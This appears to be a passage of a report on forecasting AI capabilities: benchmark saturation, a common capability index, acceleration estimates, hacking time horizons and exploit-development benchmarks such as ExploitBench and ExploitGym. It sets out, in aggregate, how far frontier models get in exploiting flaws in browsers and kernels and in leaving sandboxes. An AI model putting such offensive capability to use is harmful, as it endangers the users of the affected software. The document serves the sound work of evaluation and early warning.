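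Howe also measured false alarms in runs where the skill was blocked from developing. In the first language, the precursor caused none. In a second language, looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the precursor raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. When the rule also required the first signs of the skill in the model's behaviour, these false alarms disappeared, and the median notice in that language was 1,900 steps. With the right rule for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

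The precursor also came before the skill in three families of public models, none larger than about a billion parameters. However, Howe states that the method is not established for frontier models. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one large model has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. The notice would also be short. In Howe's experiments, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the skill's appearance. If a frontier model followed the same pattern and acquired a skill on day 100 of training, the alarm would come on day 84. The developer could use those 16 days to prepare a test or pause the run, but not to build safeguards that take a year.

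## How fast general benchmarks fill up

Most skills of frontier models have no known precursor, but there is a long record of the models' test scores. No single benchmark covers much of that record, because most tests saturate within one to three years. Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, built a common index in their "Rosetta Stone" paper to get around this. Epoch AI maintains it as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can help show whether a score rose fast because the tasks were alike or because models were improving quickly.

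### Building the scale

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside sources, whose prompts and scaffolds vary. The team left out any model with three or fewer scores. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

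The gaps in the data are tolerable as long as the tests overlap. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores that illustrate this. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult competition for school students. GPT-5 solved 91% of OTIS Mock AIME and 27% of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. GPT-4's scores show how far apart the first two tests are in difficulty, and GPT-5's scores show the gap between the second and third. GSM8K and FrontierMath can therefore be placed on the same scale even if no model takes both.

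The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts each score with the logistic formula, then adjusts all these values together to minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time.

The scores determine only relative positions, because the predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

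To check the fit, Ho and colleagues split the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The predictions explained about 86% of the variation, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The scale also predicted METR's time horizons for models held out of the comparison, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But every model in these checks already had scores on several other tests, and it is harder to predict results for a model that nobody has tested yet.

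### Slopes and the spread of tasks

A steep slope means that a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. The table below gives values for five benchmarks. The values for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, come from Epoch AI. Those for GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME are rough fits to the scores in *Interpreting ECI*. Those for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, are derived from a published toy model. The last column assumes that the best models gain 15 index points a year, roughly their pace after April 2024.

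| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope per point | Points from 10% to 90% | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 108 | about 0.14 | 31 | 25 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | about 138 | about 0.25 | 18 | 14 |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 55 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 21 | 17 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 161.6 | about 0.20 | 22 | 17 |

The values come from different editions of the index, so differences of a few points mean little. The contrast between WeirdML and the rest is large enough to be meaningful despite this.

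These slopes also put an upper limit on the spread of task difficulty. If each task flipped instantly from failed to solved, the standard deviation of the thresholds would be about 1.81 divided by the slope. At 5 points per doubling, that is 9 points (a little under 2 doublings) for ARC-AGI and 23 points (about 4.5 doublings) for WeirdML. The true spread is smaller, because gradual improvement on single tasks also flattens the curve. Even so, ARC-AGI's spread is much wider than the standard deviation of half a doubling in the narrow domain imagined earlier, though the spread of a set of similar hacking tasks might not be.

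Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated these difficulties, because most models still scored near zero, which left little information for the fit. A new benchmark may therefore be closer to being solved than its position on the index suggests.

### The range a benchmark can measure

A benchmark is a measuring instrument that works well only over part of the scale. If every model fails nearly all the tasks, or solves nearly all of them, large differences in capability produce small differences in the score. For a score p and a slope a, the uncertainty in a model's position is roughly

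error in index points = noise in the score / (a × p × (1 − p))

The toy model, which uses Epoch AI's public code, applies this to FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% puts an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, and a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The noise in both scores is a little under 4 percentage points, but p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 95%, so a percentage point near 95% represents about five times as much capability as one near 50%.

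The formula gives the same error at 5% as at 95%, which is a problem for early warning. If scores rise 15 points a year, an error of 4 points in either direction equals more than three months of progress. The first few successes on a dangerous benchmark show that scores have started to rise, but it remains unclear how far.

The toy model probably exaggerates this, since real scores vary less near the ends of the range. If the noise shrinks there as Epoch AI's current method assumes, the error at 95% is about 1.7 points, still more than twice the error in the middle. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

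Test designers have to trade precision against range. A thousand questions of equal difficulty would measure models near that level very precisely but provide almost no information about other models. Spreading the same number of questions over a wide range of difficulty would give a rougher measurement, but the score would start to move earlier. For a warning system, the wider range is usually worth the loss of precision.

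### FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

Two recent benchmarks filled up at very different speeds. The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

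These curves are easier to compare using the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), than percentages, because a gain of one percentage point takes much more improvement near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds equal a(C − D), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so they rise in a straight line if capability does.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
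|---|---|---|
| First score | 5% | 2.5% |
| Latest score | 97.6% | 41.3% |
| Log-odds | −2.94 to 3.71 | −3.66 to −0.35 |
| Time between | 14 months | 13 months |
| Rise per month | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Time from 10% to 90% at this rate | 9 months | 17 months |

If the best Tier 4 score rose in a straight line, it passed 50% around January 2026, six months after it stood at 5%. The best Remote Labor Index score would reach 90% around September 2027 if its pace held. Each estimate relies on only two scores. The first version of Tier 4 also had errors in about 40% of its problems, so nobody could have scored much above 60%. Correcting for this raises the starting score to about 8% and lowers the monthly rise to 0.44.

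Tier 4 rose nearly twice as fast, but the two curves can't show why. The monthly rise is a product:

rise in log-odds per month = slope × index points gained per month

At the general pace of 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, Tier 4 would need a slope of 0.38 to rise by 0.48 a month, which would mean its tasks are bunched together in difficulty. With a slope of 0.20, models would have to gain about 2.3 points a month, which would mean progress is fast. Both combinations produce the same curve, but they call for different responses because bunching is specific to one benchmark, while faster progress would shorten the warning in every domain.

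Researchers can separate a benchmark's slope from the speed of progress by comparing models released at the same time on a common scale. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on the same day in August 2025. With reasoning effort set to high, they solved 8%, 20% and 27% of the first three FrontierMath tiers. The speed of progress can't explain those differences, since no time had passed between the releases. Across all the benchmarks, the three models' results put them at about 139, 144 and 150 on the index. The change in FrontierMath score over that range gives a slope of about 0.13 per point. Once researchers know a benchmark's slope, they can work out the speed of progress from how the benchmark's scores rise over time.

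For Tier 4, the toy model's slope of 0.20 implies a gain of about 33 index points in 14 months, or 28 a year. If general capability rose at the same rate during the months covered by the Remote Labor Index, that benchmark has a slope of only about 0.11, and going from 10% to 90% on it takes about 40 index points. The two benchmarks would then fill up at different speeds mostly because the difficulty of their tasks is spread differently. This reading is tentative because it assumes that progress in mathematics matched progress in freelance work, and it depends on a final score of 97.6%, where the toy model's error grows to 8 points.

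### Whether progress has sped up

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores on the general index, placing the break where it best fit the data. The break came in April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 on the index's current scale. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

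Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on the general index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, and compared how well each curve predicted the next six months. On the first three, the best option was one line for ordinary models and a separate line, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training.

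The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, so progress in hacking may well have sped up in the same way. Computers can rarely check advice for a biology laboratory, and the evidence for acceleration is much weaker there.

Scores may have begun rising even faster in late 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and examined the company's internal version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1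 and 2.9, and including all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an index can't measure the speed of progress. People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The fit can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and width. The data provide little support for any one shape, since Ho and colleagues got equally good predictions from an S-curve and from a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The choice of shape hardly affects the ranking of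 models, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed requires equal distances on the index to mean equal gains in ability, and nobody has shown that they do.

Even if the scale is sound, an acceleration takes time to notice. Ho and colleagues simulated models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed and found that their method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was four times the moderate level as when it was half that level. It was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. A larger acceleration was barely easier to detect than a doubling.

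The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If there were a one in ten chance that progress had doubled in speed, and the method always detected a doubling, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

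If progress doubles in speed and nobody notices for three months, models will advance as far in that time as planners had expected them to in six months.

### Abilities that one number hides

GPT-6 Astra's abilities are uneven. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table, half the score of Fable 5.2. A single capability score doesn't show such differences, so it could miss a dangerous ability.

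Ho and colleagues accept that ability has more than one dimension. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI in which two factors explained most of the variation between models. One was close to the general index. The other separated models strong at agentic coding but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Burnham named it "Claudiness" after the Claude models, which show it most. Ho and colleagues argue that the index alone still predicts most scores well. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, too, models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

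Developers might also inflate the index by training for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences.

Neither result shows how well the index predicts dangerous abilities. A direct test would hide all the cyber or biology scores, predict them from the rest and report the errors. Ho and colleagues' data could not support this test for hacking, because they included only one hacking benchmark, Cybench, on which most models scored low. *BRIDGE* (2026) provides some indirect support. It estimated the difficulty of individual tasks from models' results and found that difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. After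 calibrating the scale on tasks with known human times, such as METR's, it predicted times for Cybench that agreed well with the human times available. Hacking tasks therefore seem to fit on the same scale as other software tasks, though the same finding would be more surprising for laboratory work.

Epoch AI has since built separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber (*Domain-specific ECI*). The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so the cyber index adds 34 more. The method forces each domain to grow at the same long-run pace as the general index, so it can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at everything else. It can show when one model jumps ahead.

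Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the cyber trend in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that it was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The two models looked about equal at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests. Anyone who had planned safeguards around the trend would have had about seven months less warning than expected for Mythos.

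## Short hacking tasks timed against human experts

Epoch AI's cyber index can show that one model is ahead of another, but a five-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular hacking task. Time horizons are more concrete because they compare a model with people doing the same tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses time horizons to track hacking ability. In spring 2026, two models solved almost all of its short hacking tasks, more than a year earlier than expected from the trend.

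### How the method works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their 170 tasks ranged from picking a script out of a list of files, which takes about three seconds, to software projects that take up to 30 hours. They first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

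They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted the same logistic curve as before to its successes and failures. Difficulty was the logarithm of human time, and capability was the logarithm of the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2's 50% horizon was 2 seconds in 2019, and o3's was 110 minutes in 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months at both success rates.

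METR's current doubling times are shorter, partly because the tasks changed. They are 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (4.3 months), even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. The estimated horizon of one early GPT-4 version fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

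The length of a horizon also depends on whom the testers time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. A task that takes an outside expert 12 hours might take someone who knows the system well an hour or two. The choice of people affects the doubling time less, because it shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

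### AISI's hacking tasks

AISI calls its set of self-contained hacking tasks the narrow cyber suite. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports 80% horizons for the suite. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and this limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do.

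Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

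Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. Six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit.

AISI also sorts the tasks by the experience they normally require. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, which usually calls for ten or more years in cybersecurity. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview, with a larger token budget, succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time. The first successes therefore gave about a year's warning before models could do most of this work, much more than the trend in task length gave.

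### Lyptus Research's estimate

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, applied METR's method to a separate collection of 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, reached horizons of about three hours. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* notes that both models were above the two fitted trend lines, which was a hint of faster progress before Mythos Preview.

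Lyptus reported time horizons at 50% success, and AISI at 80%. If 80% horizons in hacking are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as they are in software, Lyptus's three hours become roughly 30 to 50 minutes. Extending AISI's 4.7-month doubling trend from Sonnet 4.5 gives about 30 minutes for February 2026. By this rough conversion, the two groups found similar horizons as well as similar doubling times, despite using different tasks and experts.

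The agreement is recent. A forerunner of the Lyptus study, described by Peters in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), found a doubling time of about 5 months but a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Reaching about three hours by February 2026 would take five doublings in eight months, while Lyptus's own trend would give only 1.4. Much of the difference probably comes from the human timings, because the earlier work relied heavily on hacking competitions, where the recorded time is that of the fastest team or person. Peters agreed in the discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) that this could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

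### A forecast from the trend

Suppose someone in February 2026 wanted to predict when a model would reach the end of AISI's suite. The calculation needs only the current horizon, the target and the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours is a 45-fold increase, or 5.5 doublings. That takes 26 months at 4.7 months per doubling and 44 months at 8 months per doubling. The table also lists the dates that other published trends would have given, counting from Sonnet 4.5's release.

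| Trend | Doubling time | Months from 16 minutes to 12 hours | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 44 | mid-2029 |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 31 | spring 2028 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 26 | late 2027 |
| METR, software since 2024 | 2.9 months | 16 | early 2027 |

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and AISI reported in May that the model had solved all six of the longest tasks. It came about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, so the horizon would have had to double every five or six weeks to cover 5.5 doublings in that time. Someone forecasting in February with AISI's newest figure would have expected this to take another 21 months, but it took two or three.

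This forecast is too slow partly because it starts from one model, Sonnet 4.5, instead of the fitted trend for the best models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking. If the trend line was one doubling higher at the time, starting from it shortens the forecast from 26 months to 21. But the starting point can't explain the whole error. To get a correct forecast of seven months at AISI's faster pace, the best models would have needed an 80% horizon of more than four hours in September 2025. Lyptus put the best models of February 2026 at about three hours, even at the easier 50% standard.

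A similar forecast for software also soon looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, somewhat more than the long-run trend implied. By February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so the horizon needed to double only once in the remaining ten months. The paper cautions against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people.

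### Why the suite could no longer measure the best models

The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve drops to 80% success, so testers can only locate it if the model fails often enough. When a model solves nearly every task up to 12 hours, a curve that drops at 15 hours fits the results almost as well as one that drops after several days. AISI's ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore have very high upper ends. Without the token limit, success was so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

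Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80% of all hacking tasks of this length would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time. Solving six out of six rules out only success rates below about 61%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same six tasks would show how reliably the model solves them, but little about other tasks of the same length.

The lengths of these tasks are uncertain too, since AISI has only a few human timings for them. If the 12-hour task really takes an expert three hours, the distance from Sonnet 4.5 shrinks by two doublings, and the forecast at 4.7 months per doubling falls from 26 months to about 16. AISI says a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower the estimated horizons.

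By this point the tasks also couldn't rank the two new models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's expert-level tasks, but Claude Mythos ranked higher in Epoch AI's later index.

METR has the same difficulty with software. When it enlarged its task collection, it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do because it had too few hard tasks.

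### Possible causes of the break

The break in AISI's trend could mean that models had begun improving faster. It could also mean that the thresholds of the longer tasks lie close together, so that one ordinary improvement took models past many of them. Or the suite may contain too few hard tasks to show the limits of the new models' ability. More than one of these explanations could be true. A shortage of hard tasks would be the least worrying, because better tests could restore much of the warning.

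There is good evidence that progress did speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic put the overall speed-up at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) At twice AISI's pace, the 5.5 doublings would take 13 months. At three times the pace, they would take almost 9, still a little longer than the seven months observed.

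Results outside AISI's suite also show a smaller jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, whereas the forecast from Sonnet 4.5 was wrong by 19 months. In software, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. METR judged its results for Mythos 5 consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

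Clustering probably contributed as well. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes fall in the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI. If hacking tasks behave the same way, going from 16 to 30 minutes required little improvement in capability. But that step is only 0.9 doublings, or about four months at AISI's pace. A larger effect would require a second such range, above 30 minutes and specific to hacking.

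Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, make such a stretch plausible. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on its hardest group of tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These tasks involve finding several flaws and combining them into a working attack. If "near zero" means 5%, the log-odds rose by about 0.67 a month, compared with 0.48 for FrontierMath Tier 4. At 0.67 a month, scores on the group would rise from 10% to 90% in under seven months. However, Irregular used different scaffolds at different times, so better testing could account for part of the rise.

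Testers could distinguish these explanations by running existing models on new tasks. AISI could time experts on several dozen hacking tasks between one hour and two weeks long, then run Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on all of them under the same conditions. If the old suite just had too few hard tasks, Mythos Preview would fail many of the new ones and its horizon would move back towards the trend. If thresholds are clustered, its lead over the older models would be very large on tasks of certain lengths or types and modest on the rest. If models did improve that much faster, the lead would be large at every length, and measures of other skills should have risen faster in the same months.

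On the evidence so far, Mythos Preview was a jump of several months, and AISI's suite made it look larger than it was. The suite did correctly show that older forecasts were too slow, since models reached long hacking tasks sooner than any of the fitted trends implied.

### Later results

AISI used the suite again in July 2026 to compare open-weight models with closed ones, but reported success rates by difficulty level rather than a new time horizon. The suite can still distinguish between weaker models because they fail enough of its tasks. AISI found that on 70 of the 96 tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had four months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. Lyptus had independently estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

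Measuring the most capable models remains a problem in software too. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In hacking, attention has moved from short tasks to whole simulated networks. Two models had solved the hardest of AISI's networks by 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risk.

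## From finding software flaws to exploiting them

AISI's hacking tasks usually require a model both to find a flaw in a program and to exploit it, which are different skills. A typical flaw first shows up as a crash, when unusual input makes the program mishandle its memory. Most crashes are of little use to an attacker, who needs to control what the program does next. Defenders can fix a flaw without being able to exploit it, so they benefit when models are good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. This was still true of models in early March 2026, but it changed about a month later in the clearest burst yet reported in hacking.

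### Two exploits, then 181

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. In two weeks it found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla classed as high-severity. Anthropic then gave the model these flaws and asked it to exploit them to read and write a file on the target computer. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total.

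That report came out on 6 March. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times on the same material and gained partial control another 29 times.

Anthropic describes the test in its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing before release. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and gets five trials per group, or 250 in all. It attacks only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox (a barrier that limits the damage from a hijacked web page) or its other layers of defence. A controlled crash earns half a point, and running the attacker's own code earns a full point. The 181 exploits are therefore 72.4% of the trials. Opus 4.6 reached 0.8%, or two trials, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary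 of the card's charts.

Each trial starts from one group of crashes, but the model may look through all the crashes and pick the most promising. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever group it started from. *Section 3*, a summary of the card's chapter on hacking, reports that the rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of them, and not reliably.

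The 181 successes therefore count as far fewer than 181 independent tasks. As with AISI's six longest tasks, repeated success shows how reliably the model exploits two particular flaws, but little about what share of Firefox's flaws it can exploit. Since any one flaw was enough, the result depended mainly on the easiest ones. The jump shows that capability passed one or two thresholds, but is no evidence that many thresholds lie close together.

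In the second version, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, so it could usually control a crash but could seldom turn that into a complete exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without the two best flaws. It gained at least partial control in 12.0% of trials, up from 4.4%, and all or most of these successes were partial. Anthropic guesses, from reading a few transcripts, that Sonnet recognised the best flaws, spent its effort on them and failed, but explored more widely when they were removed. Including very attractive targets in a test can therefore hide some of what a weaker model can do.

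### Where each model stops

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) assigned each flaw separately, so models could not choose the easiest. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and left the engine's normal defences on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model receives the patch that fixes the flaw, like an attacker who studies an update before everyone has installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can exploit newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, a task that used to take weeks.

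ExploitBench splits the work into 16 abilities in five tiers. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some access to memory inside V8's sandbox, gain access to memory outside it, and take control of the program. Automatic checks confirm each ability. Every model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The table counts the flaws on which at least one run reached each stage. The last two columns both belong to the top tier.

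| Model | Reaches the code | Triggers the flaw | Memory inside sandbox | Memory outside sandbox | Redirects the program | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
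| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Success drops sharply at two points. The weakest four models trigger flaws but rarely or never get useful access to memory. The next four get that access but almost never leave the sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this second drop "the next capability cliff". Together, the eight public models got access inside the sandbox 54 times and went further only twice, both times with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview went further on 21 of 35 flaws.

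Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview meets no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already left the sandbox. It gained access inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and failed to get out on 14 of them, more than it lost at any other stage. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 together failed there 49 times out of 51. The sandbox was the hardest barrier for both the strongest model and those just below it. This is useful for warning because a tester who sees several models fail at the same obstacle knows to watch for one getting past it, although not when that will happen.

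In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws to run its own code, and no other model did so with any. In a variant where the test software urges the model to continue, Mythos Preview succeeded on 16, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across the two set-ups. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. Zero successes on 41 flaws are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so the other models may be more capable than the table suggests. Their failed runs stopped at many different points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit, so they did not simply run out of turns.

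### A wider sample of flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to use that flaw to run unauthorised code, with standard defences off. A success counts only if an AI judge finds that it used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

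| Model | Exploits using the assigned flaw | Exploits using any flaw | Assigned flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157, a tenfold increase. Mythos Preview still failed on 83% of the tasks, so their thresholds must be widely spread. Wang and colleagues don't have a solution for every task, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Their runs, some of which lasted six hours, solved 239 different tasks in total, so at least that many are possible.

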